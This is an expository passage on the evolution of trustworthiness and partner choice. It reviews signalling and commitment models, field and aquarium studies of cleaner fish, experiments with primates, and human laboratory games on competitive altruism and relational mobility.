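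A hunter who feeds the camp shows that he can hunt, but not that he would divide a catch fairly. In *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) point out that people may do better with a less skilled hunter who shares more. They cite research on the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia, who most often chose partners for generosity rather than skill.

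In the simulations in Roberts (2020), *Honest signalling of cooperative intentions*, individuals differed only in strategy, not in ability. They could give up 10 points to help someone publicly, choose partners by whether they had helped, and cooperate with a partner or not. A cooperator gave up 1 point and the partner gained 10. Helping, choosing by reputation and cooperating all reached high levels, although most populations of this kind would be expected to lose, within 100 generations, a habit that used up points and brought no return. Helping became an honest signal because cooperators gained more from a good reputation than defectors did, as in the worked example. Defectors in this model cheat only because they have inherited that strategy.

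People may also let a partner down because they have something better to do. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, modelled two people who decide separately whether to stay in a partnership or walk away. If both stay, each gains an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Neither knows the other's amount. Someone who stays when the other leaves gets nothing, and someone who walks away gets a fixed amount whatever the other does.

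Suppose walking away is worth 0.3. The 30 per cent of people who value the partnership at less than that will leave, so staying succeeds at most 70 per cent of the time and is worth the risk only for people who value the partnership above 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7). If everyone below 0.43 leaves, the threshold rises to 0.53, and it keeps rising until nobody stays. Quillien showed that distrust ends every partnership in this way once walking away is worth more than 0.25.

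A small gift can prevent this. Someone who plans to leave gains nothing by giving one, because the partner's decision makes no difference to them. If a gift costs 0.01, and people stay only when both have given one, everyone who values the partnership above about 0.31 can give and stay. Promises alone would not work here, because people who planned to leave could make them too.

### Caring about the partner, and caring about the future

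People who benefit from a partner's wellbeing have a stake in that partner, and so have less reason to cheat them. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, modelled help as a signal of this stake. For example, a mother might be deciding whether to leave her toddler with a man in her camp. If she trusts him and he watches the child, each gains 6 points. If he goes to sleep instead, he gains 9 and she loses 3. If she does not trust him, neither gains anything. His stake in her, *V*, is the value to him of each point she gains, so if *V* is 0.5, a gain of 2 points to her is worth 1 point to him. By staying awake he gives up 3 points but leaves her 9 points better off, so he will watch the child if *V* is more than a third.

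Before she decides, he can give her food worth *g* points. Write *R* for what each gains if he honours her trust (6), *T* for what he gains by betraying it (9) and *S* for what she then gets (−3). The gift is an honest signal if

*V*(trustworthy) × (*g* + *R*) + *R* > cost of the gift > *V*(untrustworthy) × (*g* + *S*) + *T*

If the food is worth 6 points to her, a man with a stake of 0.5 would give up as many as 12 points to provide it and win her trust. A man with no stake would give up as many as 9. A man whose stake is just under a third would give up almost 10, because he likes her enough to enjoy her having the food but not enough to stay awake. Giving up between 10 and 12 points therefore proves that a man can be trusted. That is more than the food is worth to her, and he would give up less than 3 points if the gift had no effect on her trust.

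This model may help to explain why people signal by helping rather than in some other way, a question that Roberts and colleagues say signalling theory leaves open. People with a stake in someone already have a reason to help them. Others can learn to treat help as a clue that someone has such a stake, and people then benefit from helping more than they otherwise would. The model also doesn't require the two people to deal with each other again, since relatives, for example, have a stake in each other even if they part for good. But having a stake in one person doesn't mean having a stake in others. The man's gift shows that he values this mother, but he might still sleep while minding someone else's child.

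Patience would make a person trustworthy more generally. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe build on an earlier model by Lie-Panis and André in which a person meets one chooser after another, and each chooser knows whether the person honoured trust last time. Suppose a person gains 1 point whenever someone trusts them, and gives up 0.5 points if they repay that trust, which secures the next chooser's trust. A patient person, who values a point in the next round at 0.75 points now, will repay it, while an impatient person, who values it at only 0.25, will cheat. Impatience could also explain why the cheat in the worked example took 3 points at once and gave up the chance of 10.

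Lie-Panis and Hilbe then let people invest in becoming better partners, for instance by learning a community's language. In their main example, people who invest give up only 0.5 points when they repay trust, instead of 0.9. If choosers can see who has invested, investing is worth 1.5 points to a patient person, who will keep finding partners, but only 0.25 to an impatient one, who will cheat the first partner and get no others. If people must give up between 0.25 and 1.5 points to invest, only the patient do so, and the investment reveals their patience even though it helps nobody at the time. If they must give up less than 0.25, both kinds invest and choosers learn nothing.

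The simulations gave less encouraging results than the equations. When investing required a large sacrifice and trusting was risky, making investments visible produced only a little cooperation. When conditions were more favourable, agents cooperated less if choosers could see the investments than if they could not.

### A conscience that others can detect

A partner who is honest only for the sake of later rewards may still steal when nobody could find out. The economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience solves this problem. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he modelled situations in which people do better if they can commit to doing something that will later seem unattractive.

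Suppose a shopkeeper wants to open a branch in a distant town. With an honest manager, she and the manager would each gain 5 points. But the manager could secretly take 8 and leave her with a loss. A manager who cares only about money would do this, and because she can foresee it, she does not open the branch and he gets nothing. A manager who would feel too guilty to steal gets the job and earns 5 points, provided she can tell that he has a conscience. His conscience keeps him from taking 3 more points, but he would not have been hired without it.

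This is why Frank is interested in blushing. A blush can give away a lie, but people who are known to blush are easier to trust. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank's later book treats anger in a similar way. Anger can drive people to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, just as guilt can stop them from cheating when they would gain from it.

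### Mimics and the cost of checking

A manager who felt no guilt but could blush at will would do better still, because he would get the job and take the 8 points. Such mimics should spread until employers can no longer learn anything from a blush. One reply is that people check more carefully when mimics are more common, and Friedman describes the resulting balance in *The Rational Bully*. If everyone were honest, employers would not bother to check, and a fairly competent liar could earn an honest worker's higher wages while also profiting from dishonesty. As liars became more common, employers would check more and liars would gain less.

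The model by Gintis and his co-authors shows how to calculate when checking is worthwhile. It concerns ability, but the arithmetic also applies to honesty. If there are plenty of good partners to be found, checking pays when

(value of a good partner − value of a bad one) × proportion of bad partners > cost of checking

If a good partner is worth 10 points, a bad one is worth 2, and checking a candidate uses up 0.4, then checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 per cent of candidates are bad. Below that level people stop checking, so mimics can spread until they pass the threshold, when people check again and mimics lose their partners. If checking used up half as many points, the threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent. Checking helps only if it can tell mimics from good partners, so no amount of it would work against a perfect mimic.

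If the proportions of honest people and mimics settle into a balance, both types do equally well on average, since otherwise one would still be spreading at the other's expense. Honesty can therefore survive without making honest people richer than cheats. A study that found no difference in their incomes would neither refute nor support Frank's theory.

Heintz and colleagues ask why natural selection would produce a real concern for others when people could calculate which good deeds will improve their reputation. One reason is that people who calculate can misjudge the risk of being caught. Suppose stealing brings 1 point and discovery would end a partnership worth 10. Stealing is worthwhile on average if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Someone who estimates the chance at 5 per cent when it is really 20 will steal, gaining 1 point but losing 2 on average. People with a conscience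 make the opposite mistake of staying honest when they could safely steal, so natural selection would favour them for this reason only if they lose less through their mistakes than people who calculate.

Heintz and colleagues also argue that choosers consider motives, because someone who helped for selfish reasons is less likely to help again. If choosers judge motives accurately enough, the best way to seem caring is to actually care about others. The argument depends on how well people can detect cheats, and Heintz and colleagues give no figure for how accurate choosers would have to be.

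Heintz and colleagues suggest that people want to think of themselves as good partners, and judge their own conduct much as a watchful partner would. Such a conscience would let them cheat a little without thinking worse of themselves. In experiments that reward cheating, people tend to cheat, but only by small amounts. However, Heintz and colleagues developed their hypothesis partly to explain this pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of it.

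## Partner choice in other animals

An animal can leave a bad partner for a better one without having a conscience or a theory of signals. So if partner choice rewards good conduct as the models predict, it should do so in other species too. Biologists have looked for this effect most thoroughly on coral reefs.

### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* keeps a small territory on the reef, where it eats parasites off the skin of visiting larger fish, its clients. Bshary and Noë report in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that clients with access to a cleaner grow larger, are in better condition and are less anaemic.

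But cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* points out that this temptation should grow during a visit, because fewer parasites are left. A client jolts when a cleaner bites off mucus, so observers can count the bites. Most clients do not eat fish, so they cannot exploit the cleaner in return. The cleaner is therefore in much the same position as the trustee in a trust game. The client has let it come close, and it can either eat the parasites or take the mucus it prefers.

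Bshary calls it cheating when a cleaner fish bites a client to eat its mucus. Noë sees the mucus as part of what the cleaner takes in exchange for its service, an amount that can vary with supply and demand. In Noë's view, a client that leaves after a bite is rejecting a poor exchange, not reacting to a breach of trust. On both views, cleaners that bite too much lose clients.

Some clients, called "visitors", range over several cleaning stations, while "residents" have access to only one. Visitors use partner choice. They tend to return after good service, and to go elsewhere next time if the cleaner bit them or kept them waiting. Residents use partner control by chasing the cleaner instead, and they get better treatment at their next visit.

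Clients can also learn by watching. A cleaner has between 800 and 3,000 interactions a day, often with other fish nearby. In the field, clients almost always invite a cleaner to inspect them if they have just seen it finish peacefully with another fish. They do so less often if they have seen nothing, and least often if they have seen a conflict.

Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested both sides of this in aquariums. In one experiment, a client could watch two cleaners, each of which had a model client fish, through one-way mirrors. The researchers smeared prawn on one model, and the cleaner beside it spent an average of 250 seconds of the ten-minute trial there, compared with 20 seconds for the cleaner whose model had no food. In each of two runs of 14 trials, the client spent significantly more than half of its time near the busier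 cleaner.

Neither cleaner cheated, so the clients were not choosing between an honest cleaner and a dishonest one. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* suggests that they may simply have avoided the risk of an unknown cleaner. Food is another possible explanation. Bshary and Grutter put the same amount of prawn in both compartments, but on one side it sank to the bottom and the cleaner ignored it, so clients could see a fish feeding only on the other side.

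The other experiment tested whether cleaners would give up food they liked to keep a bystander from leaving. Two plates on levers stood in for clients. Each held two fish flakes and two pieces of prawn, which cleaners prefer. For 12 cleaners, the researchers removed only the plate from which the fish ate prawn. For another 12, they removed both plates, as if a waiting client had seen the bite and fled. A cleaner in this second group could get three items if it ate the flakes on the first plate and then a piece of prawn, but five if it ate the flakes on both plates before taking any prawn.

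After some practice, the cleaners had 20 rounds. Those that stood to lose the second plate ate only flakes from the first in a median of 7 rounds, compared with 1.5 for the others. These cleaners had learned to hold back to keep a second customer, though they did so in only about a third of rounds. The researchers had decided in advance that the "bystander" would leave, so the experiment shows only how cleaners respond to choosy onlookers. The evidence that onlookers are choosy comes from the field and the mirror experiment.

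Cleaner fish are the clearest case outside our own species because observers can see nearly every step: the cleaner's temptation to cheat, the clients' freedom to leave, the bystanders' reaction and the food that the cleaner gains or loses. Clients that cannot get away provide a natural comparison. Bshary and Noë describe a slow-swimming pufferfish that jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner, which suggests that cleaners were feeding on its mucus and removing no parasites.

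Even so, partner choice explains only part of how well cleaners behave. After accounting for body size, researchers find that residents get about as good service as visitors, apparently because they chase cleaners that bite. Fish-eating clients get the best service, whether or not they can go elsewhere, presumably because they could eat the cleaner. When researchers removed almost half of the cleaners from a reef, clients had fewer alternatives, so the remaining cleaners could have treated them worse with less risk of losing them, but clients did not jolt more often.

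Some cleaners also exploit the clients' habit of watching. Cleaners can calm a client by stroking it with their fins, which brings them no food. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes individuals that stroke small residents, which attracts bystanders, and then bite the bystanders. On one Egyptian reef, clients swam away from frequent biters more often than from other cleaners, so biters did lose clients. But none of these studies compared how many offspring the two kinds of cleaner left, so they don't show whether losing clients meant leaving fewer offspring.

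### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees can also learn which partner to choose. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzee cooperators* (2006) describes an experiment by Alicia Melis and colleagues at a sanctuary in Uganda. A chimpanzee could reach a tray of food only if it and a partner pulled the two ends of a rope at the same time. It could unlock a door to let in one of two partners, Bwambale or Mawa. Bwambale waited for his partner and nearly always got the food, while Mawa, the dominant chimpanzee, often pulled too early and lost it. The six chimpanzees tested showed no preference in their first session, but in a session on a later day they chose Bwambale in 30 of the 34 trials in which they let a partner in.

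The chimpanzees turned away the dominant animal, so attraction to dominance cannot explain their choice, but attraction to food explains it fairly well. They tended to keep a partner after a success and switch after a failure, and this simple rule is enough to penalise a bad collaborator. But Mawa lacked patience or skill, and he gained nothing by pulling early, so the experiment did not test whether chimpanzees prefer partners who resist a temptation to cheat. The choosers also relied on their own dealings with the two partners rather than on reputation.

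*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) reports a later test for competitive helping. Each chimpanzee in the role of proposer had eight grapes and used a stick to push some of them towards another chimpanzee, the responder. If the responder accepted, the proposer kept the rest, and otherwise the proposer got nothing. In half of the sessions, two proposers competed and the responder could accept only one offer. Seven chimpanzees took part, five of them as proposers, in seven groups of three.

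Competition did not make proposers more generous overall. Estimated offers averaged 31 per cent of the grapes with a rival and 37 per cent without one, a difference well within the variation in offers. But proposers were more likely to raise their offers over a session when they had a rival. The probability that a proposer's last offer was higher than its first was 0.57 with a rival and 0.37 without. Proposers raised their offer about half of the time after a rejection, but only 29 per cent of the time after an acceptance. When one proposer could see the other's offer before making its own, proposers that had just been rejected outbid low offers more often than expected by chance.

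The rise in offers is weaker evidence than it looks, because opening offers were lower with a rival (2.27 grapes against 3.52) and so had more room to increase. Responders took the larger offer in 88 per cent of the competitive trials, but they needed only to prefer more grapes to do so. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues acknowledge that the game can be read as bargaining. Unlike competitive helping, the game offered no later partnership to compete for.

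Evidence from bonobos suggests that animals do not always prefer helpful partners. In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed 24 bonobos cartoons in which a circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The bonobos then chose between paper cut-outs of the two shapes, each lying on a piece of apple. They picked the hinderer 62.5 per cent of the time. When the shapes pushed a lifeless ball instead, the bonobos showed no significant preference, so the direction of movement does not explain the result.

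The researchers then used human actors, one of whom tried to return a dropped toy to its owner and another who snatched it away. The preference for the snatcher was not significant across all 22 bonobos (55 per cent), but it was among the 14 adults (61 per cent). In a further test with 18 adults, ten moved towards the snatcher after watching the scene and three moved away. Food is unlikely to explain these results, because the bonobos got the same reward whichever shape or actor they chose in the earlier tests and got no food from either actor in the last one.

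Krupenye and Hare suspect that bonobos preferred hinderers because they looked dominant, and that bonobos benefit from having powerful allies. In a fourth experiment, 60 per cent of the bonobos' choices were for a shape that had repeatedly displaced another. Only eight of the 24 bonobos clearly favoured it, so attraction to dominance may explain only part of the preference for hinderers. If dominance is the explanation, bonobos that can push others around could be chosen as partners more often.

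The finding may not extend to other primates. Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, repeated the cartoon test with 12 monkeys, which chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times. The monkeys looked at the opening videos only about 40 per cent of the time, so many may not have understood them. Hirel and colleagues also question the test, because a large replication with human infants failed to find the expected preference for helpers. In other experiments they review, chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous person to a selfish one, cats had no preference and dogs gave mixed results.

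In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025), Brocard, Berton and colleagues had four chimpanzees and 16 students watch short films of two individuals interacting and then touch one of them on a screen. The two species responded similarly to how helpful the behaviour was. But this task measures attention rather than partner choice.

### Sociable baboons and vampire bats

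None of these experiments followed the animals long enough to count their surviving young, but field studies of baboons have. Joan Silk, Susan Alberts and Jeanne Altmann analysed 16 years of records from Amboseli in Kenya and reported in 2003 that the infants of more sociable females were more likely to survive. The association held after they allowed for the mothers' dominance rank. In 2010, Silk and other colleagues reported from Botswana that females with stronger and more stable bonds lived longer.

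This evidence concerns fitness itself, which is rare in research on social behaviour, but it links fitness to sociability rather than trustworthiness. The Kenyan study measured how much time females spent close to other adults and grooming with them. A female can score highly because she has many relatives in the group or because others seek her out, and neither shows whether she would honour trust when doing so put her at a disadvantage. Causation could also run the other way, since a healthy female may have more time and energy for company. Even if company does help infants survive, the reason could be cleaner fur or better protection from predators, without any animal choosing partners for their reliability.

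Vampire bats offer more relevant evidence, because a bat that helps another gives up food. A bat that finds no blood for two or three nights may starve, and others in the roost sometimes feed it by regurgitating part of their own meal. Gerald Wilkinson's fieldwork in the 1980s made this a textbook case of returned favours, though Hammerstein and Noë list it among several examples that later researchers doubted. One simpler explanation is that bats feed their relatives. In experiments with captive bats, Gerald Carter and Wilkinson found that food received from another bat was a better predictor of food given to it than relatedness was. They also found that females that had fed more non-relatives coped better when the researchers temporarily removed one of their main donors.

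The bats benefited from having helped many others, which suggests that generous bats build up a reserve of partners. But the bats had long direct experience of one another, so they could have returned favours without judging anyone by reputation.

### What an animal would have to remember

*Do dogs form reputations of humans?* explains that an onlooker who judges others by how they treat third parties has to recognise individuals and remember what each of them did. The standing rule requires even more information. An animal without language must gather all of this by watching.

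Client fish avoid the problem because, as Bshary and Grutter note, they react at once to what they have just seen and need no memory of it. Cleaners deal with so many clients that they can learn from constant feedback which behaviour brings them food. Bshary and Grutter argue that image scoring of this kind probably needs only simple cognition, and they expected more complex forms to be hard to find in other animals.

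Brain size is a poor guide to what a species can manage, though. In one test, an experimenter offered animals two plates with equal food and removed one of them unless the animal ate from it first. All six adult cleaners learned to eat from that plate first and so got both meals, while most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys tested failed to learn this within 100 trials. Bshary and Noë explain that simple trial-and-error learning is not enough to solve the task. Cleaners face the same problem every day, when a visitor that will leave unless served first arrives at the same time as a resident that will wait. Their skill may therefore be specific to this problem, and it does not show that they can keep track of reputations.

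Primates may be capable of more than experiments have shown. According to *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, researchers in many studies choose the pairs or offer the animals only a few possible partners. Two monkeys may then fail to cooperate because they do not get on, or do unusually well because the researchers picked them for their tolerance. Few experiments have let primates choose freely among the members of their own group.

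## Laboratory games in which players choose their partners

People can choose their partners far more freely than captive monkeys can, but *Why humans might help strangers* notes that many laboratory games assign players to each other and do not let them leave. Such games can show whether people cooperate with the partner they have, but not whether cooperating would win them a better one. To study that, researchers usually need a first stage in which players have a chance to be generous and a second in which someone who knows what they did chooses between them.

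### Giving more in order to be chosen

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, ran three versions of such a game. Two players could each give between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. One of the two then played a second game with a third person. In one version, the experimenters picked that player at random and told the third person nothing about the gifts. In another, they also picked at random, but the third person knew what each player had given. In the last version, the third person knew what each had given and could choose which of them to play with.

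Players gave more when the third person could choose a partner, but not when the third person only knew about the gifts. The most generous players were also more likely to be chosen. But people became more sceptical of generosity when a dishonest player had more to gain by faking it, as signalling models predict.

This kind of competition seems to develop during childhood. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, in which eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, shared more when they knew that someone might pick them for another game.

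Generous people can also gain standing in a group. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, had 66 students play a public goods game in groups of three. Each student had 100 pence, and the experimenters doubled the group fund. Half of the groups then saw what each member had contributed. In those groups, contributions correlated at .60 with the status members ascribed to one another, and the highest contributor was chosen as leader 82 per cent of the time. In the groups that did not see individual contributions, the highest contributor was chosen 36 per cent of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

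In a second experiment, 150 students in groups of three took money from a common pot of 500 pence. If the three tried to take more than 500 pence in total, they all got nothing. The students then rated how much they would like each of the other two as a partner in a further game. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had taken the least in their group got an average rating of 5.8, and those who had taken the most got 3.2.

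The generous players finished both experiments with less money. In the first, the highest contributors earned an average of 146 pence and the others 166. In the second, those who took least earned 147 pence and the others 208. Hardy and Van Vugt acknowledge that they could not tell whether the generous players would have made up their losses, because they never ran the further game.

How much the highest contributors would have needed to gain later depends on whom we compare them with. In the first experiment, every member got the same share of the fund, so the highest contributors ended up behind the rest of their group by the extra amount they gave, about 21 pence. To catch up, they would have had to earn 21 pence more than the others in later partnerships. But two-thirds of every penny contributed came back to the giver, so giving the extra 21 pence reduced their own earnings by only about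 7 pence. A later gain of 10 pence would therefore have left them better off than if they had given as little as the others, but still poorer than the rest of their group.

*Nice Guys Finish First*, the published version of this work, includes an experiment in which people gained more status when helping required a larger sacrifice. The earlier draft has a different third experiment, which suggests that status also affects generosity. Hardy and Van Vugt chose some of 57 students at random and told them they were the leader of their group. These leaders contributed in 81 per cent of rounds, and ordinary members in 65 per cent. So if high-status people outside the laboratory are generous, we cannot assume that generosity earned them their status.

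Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts came closer to measuring whether generosity leaves people better off. In Sylwester (2010), *The Role of Reputations in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, the prospect of being chosen made players give more than an audience alone did, as in Barclay and Willer's experiment. The students invested in a reputation and then benefited from profitable dealings with the most sought-after partners. This is evidence that a good reputation brings benefits, which neither of Hardy and Van Vugt's group experiments could show, but the payoff test requires a net gain.

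In *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, Sylwester and Roberts later compared how well partner choice and indirect reciprocity could restore cooperation when individual and group interests clashed. They concluded that partner choice could also restore cooperation. The result is encouraging for the theory, but it concerns how much the group cooperates, and a group can cooperate more without its most cooperative members ending up better off.

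### Helpers who did not compete

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, repeated Barclay and Willer's comparison among 2,253 online workers and got a different result. One worker divided 50 cents with a passive receiver, either equally or by keeping 45 cents. If the division was unfair, some third parties could spend up to 45 of their own 50 cents on helping the receiver, while others could spend the money on punishing the divider. Each cent spent gave the receiver one cent or took one from the divider.

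The experimenters next put the third parties into pairs, and one of each pair became the trustee in a trust game with a newcomer, who had 30 cents to send. As in the earlier experiment, there were three versions. In the first two, the trustee was picked at random, and the newcomer knew how the third parties had behaved in only one of them. In the last version, the newcomer chose the trustee.

Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the newcomer would know what they had done, and about 8 cents more when the newcomer could also choose a partner. The extra 3 cents could easily have been due to chance. So people gave more when somebody would know, but there was no clear sign that they were competing to be picked.

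Yet competing in generosity would have been a good way to get chosen. When two helpers had spent different amounts, newcomers chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. They also favored punishers who had spent more than their rival, but less strongly (36 times out of 56).

Newcomers had good reason to choose as they did, because third parties who had spent more on helping or punishing returned a larger share in the trust game. Spending nothing on helping predicted a low return more strongly than spending nothing on punishment did. This is some of the most direct evidence that visible generosity predicts trustworthiness, because the experimenters measured what trustees did when they had a reason to keep the money. Batistoni and colleagues also take it as support for partner choice over indirect reciprocity. Newcomers relied more on helping than on punishment, as they should have if they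 were looking for a trustworthy partner. A wish to reward good conduct explains this difference less easily.

Third parties may have had too little to gain from being chosen to try harder. Batistoni and colleagues point out that players in the earlier experiments were competing for a second game in which they would receive new money. In their own experiment, third parties were competing to be trustees, who got nothing if the newcomer sent nothing. Newcomers sent 18 cents on average, which the experimenters tripled to 54. Third parties returned about a third of what they received, so someone who was chosen could expect to keep about 36 cents, or 27 if they meant to return half.

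On these averages, a third party who spent 16 cents on helping and was chosen would finish about 20 cents ahead of one who spent nothing and was passed over. Generosity could therefore have paid, but none of the researchers' eight hypotheses concerned total earnings. Many third parties may not have worked out what they stood to gain, since about a third of them answered at least one question about the incentives wrongly. Excluding those who did so did not change the main results. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they made some decisions about it after collecting the data.

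### When choosers might want a selfish partner

In all these experiments, the chooser could expect to earn more with a generous partner. This is often true in everyday life, but someone who needs a lawyer to negotiate a divorce settlement may prefer one who concedes nothing. Kawaguchi and Kawamura (2024), in *Partner Choice does not Promote Altruism in a Joint Taking Game*, designed a game in which an observer stood to earn more by teaming up with someone selfish. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 221 participants online.

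Players showed no tendency to behave more altruistically or more selfishly, and observers preferred neither altruistic nor selfish players. Kawaguchi and Kawamura conclude that competitive helping occurs only when choosers gain from having an altruistic partner. Their result fits that explanation, but it does not show that people choose purely for profit, because observers should then have preferred selfish players. Some observers may have wanted the more profitable partner while others avoided a selfish one, which would leave no preference overall.

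Visible generosity can also fail to benefit the giver when players cannot choose their partners. In *The Perverse Costly Signaling Effect on Cooperation*, Kamei (2019) had players decide how much to give to the British Red Cross before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and told each player what their partner had given. The experimenter matched partners at random, so generous donors could not use their donations to attract other generous people. The donations significantly reduced cooperation, and a good record did not win donors their partners' cooperation.

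### Dropping partners and finding new ones

Outside the laboratory, people often choose partners by seeing less of someone who has disappointed them and more of someone else, and seldom by comparing two candidates who have just taken the same test. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis studied the first process in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011). Each player in their online game had links to several others and decided in every round whether to help all of them or none.

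Cooperation stayed high only when players could change their links often. It declined over time when the links were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them at random, and when players could change them only rarely. Players tended to cut their links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so defectors had fewer people to exploit.

The failure of fixed networks is surprising. *Know Thy Neighbor* explains that mathematical models and simulations suggest a fixed network can support cooperation by itself, because cooperators form clusters and help one another. Experiments with people have generally not found this. In Rand's experiment, cooperators needed to be able to form these clusters themselves, and quickly.

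Two kinds of people might cooperate more when others can drop them. Some like to cooperate as long as their partners do, and the freedom to choose lets them find one another. Others care only about money, but realise that cooperative partners are profitable and that they must seem cooperative themselves to attract such partners. The difference matters to anyone looking for a trustworthy partner, because people in the second group can be expected to cheat once they no longer need their reputation.

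In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) tried to separate these explanations. They used a standard test to classify people as prosocial or egoistic, then had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in networks that were all prosocial, all egoistic, or half and half. If strategy were enough, the freedom to change partners should make even a network of egoists cooperative. The researchers expected that freedom to produce cooperation only in networks with prosocial people, who would attract and keep more cooperative partners. They found that a prosocial orientation fostered cooperation and affected how the networks developed. A player's cooperation in such a network is therefore some evidence of a lasting disposition, even though everyone has a selfish reason to cooperate.

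People who leave a partner also seem to consider what that partner will do next. In *To Punish or to Leave*, one player chose which of several dice to roll, and the roll decided whether the two players got a fair or an unfair split. A player could therefore choose the die that favoured a selfish split and still roll a fair one. Of 31 people who could change partners after each roll, 24 based their decision on the die their partner had picked, while only eight responded to the split itself, including some who responded to both. The chimpanzees in the rope-pulling experiment relied more on results, which would lead them to abandon a good partner who had been unlucky, whereas most of these human players would have stayed.

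### What each side can get elsewhere

Competition for partners need not lead to fair treatment. The chimpanzees played the ultimatum game for grapes, but people usually play it for money, and neither player gets any if the responder rejects the offer. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Roth and colleagues in which several proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only one offer. The proposers rapidly raised their offers. Proposers in this position can make very generous offers without caring at all about the responder, because any proposer who offers less than a rival gets nothing.

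In an experiment by Chiang, players could see one another's past offers and decisions, and choose whom to play with in later rounds. Offers were higher than when the experimenter paired people at random. Generous proposers and tolerant responders tended to pair up, so both were rewarded for how they already behaved. Less generous proposers were left with less tolerant responders and had to improve their offers.

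*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) combined an experiment with simulations and a mathematical model, and found that partner choice led to equal divisions only when both sides could do equally well with someone else. If ten cooks are looking for work and only one restaurant is hiring, the owner can keep most of the profit however honest the cooks are. An honest cook may still get the job ahead of a dishonest one, but may not earn much from it.

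People also differ in what they can bring to a partnership. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave 336 participants, in groups of eight, either a large or a small amount of money to invest, and made each person's contributions either more or less productive. When people could choose their partners, those with both advantages dealt almost exclusively with one another. The others were left with less valuable partnerships, and the initial inequality grew.

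A poor but reliable person may therefore lose out to a richer, less reliable one. Sylwester found that players with less money gave a larger share of it when reputation was at stake. They may have been trying to make up for being less attractive partners in other respects, though they would also have had to give a larger share just to match the amounts richer players gave. In markets like these, trustworthiness could correlate only weakly with success even if everyone preferred trustworthy partners, because wealth and skill would also affect who got chosen.

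### Relational mobility

How easily people can change partners varies between societies as well as between experiments. Psychologists call this relational mobility and measure it with a questionnaire about the people around the respondent, asking, for example, whether they have many chances to meet others and would leave a group they disliked. Americans report more relational mobility than Japanese people do. According to research reviewed in Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, people in societies with high relational mobility look for new partners, advertise their own qualities and show commitment to the partners they value. In societies with low mobility, people put more effort into keeping the peace within small, close groups and expect members to punish anyone who lets the group down.

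People who think their partners can easily leave have more reason to treat them well and less reason to risk annoying them with punishment. Arai and colleagues tested this with 519 Americans and 520 Japanese, who played a trust game in which the truster could pay to take points away from a partner who had returned too little. Each participant played once as truster and once as trustee, and half knew in advance that they and their partner would then be free to part. Unknown to the participants, their partners were computer programs.

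The odds that a participant would ask for a new partner were more than four times as high if the program had returned only 20 per cent of the points instead of half, and three times as high if it had punished the participant. Punishment caused the most resentment among people who had returned 40 per cent, which gave the truster a profit and left the two sides almost equal. About 73 per cent of them wanted to leave if the program punished them, compared with roughly 30 per cent if it did not. Punishing people to keep them honest may therefore drive away some honest partners.

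Among participants who played as trustee first, and so knew nothing about their partner, those who saw more relational mobility around them tended to return more. In Japan, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived relational mobility returned roughly 5 percentage points more. Participants with higher scores also spent less on punishment when they played as truster first. Among Americans, higher scores were linked to returning more points only when participants knew that partners could leave each other. Once participants had experience with their partner, they responded mostly to how that partner had behaved.

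The comparison between the two countries does not fit this pattern. Americans returned less than the Japanese and spent more on punishment, although they live in the more mobile society and so should have done the reverse. In the first round, 76 per cent of Japanese trustees returned enough for the truster to make a profit, compared with 67 per cent of Americans. The Japanese were also more than twice as likely to return at least 60 per cent. Some other differences between the countries that affect how people treat strangers evidently mattered more here than relational mobility.

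The instructions also had a weak effect. Telling participants that partners could leave each other did not significantly raise the amount they returned overall or affect punishment. The main support for the theory is therefore a correlation with people's beliefs about their surroundings, which the experimenters did not control. People who think well of others might both assume that others make friends easily and be inclined to repay their trust.

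### Small stakes, strangers and reliable records

Most of these games involved little money, and some involved none. Arai and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their points would be exchanged for cash. Hardy and Van Vugt paid only the ten highest earners in each of their first two experiments, which gave students an extra reason to keep their money. It is hard to say which way small stakes distort the results. People may give more when giving costs them little money, but finding a good partner is also worth less effort when there is little to gain, as the third parties in the trust game may have felt.

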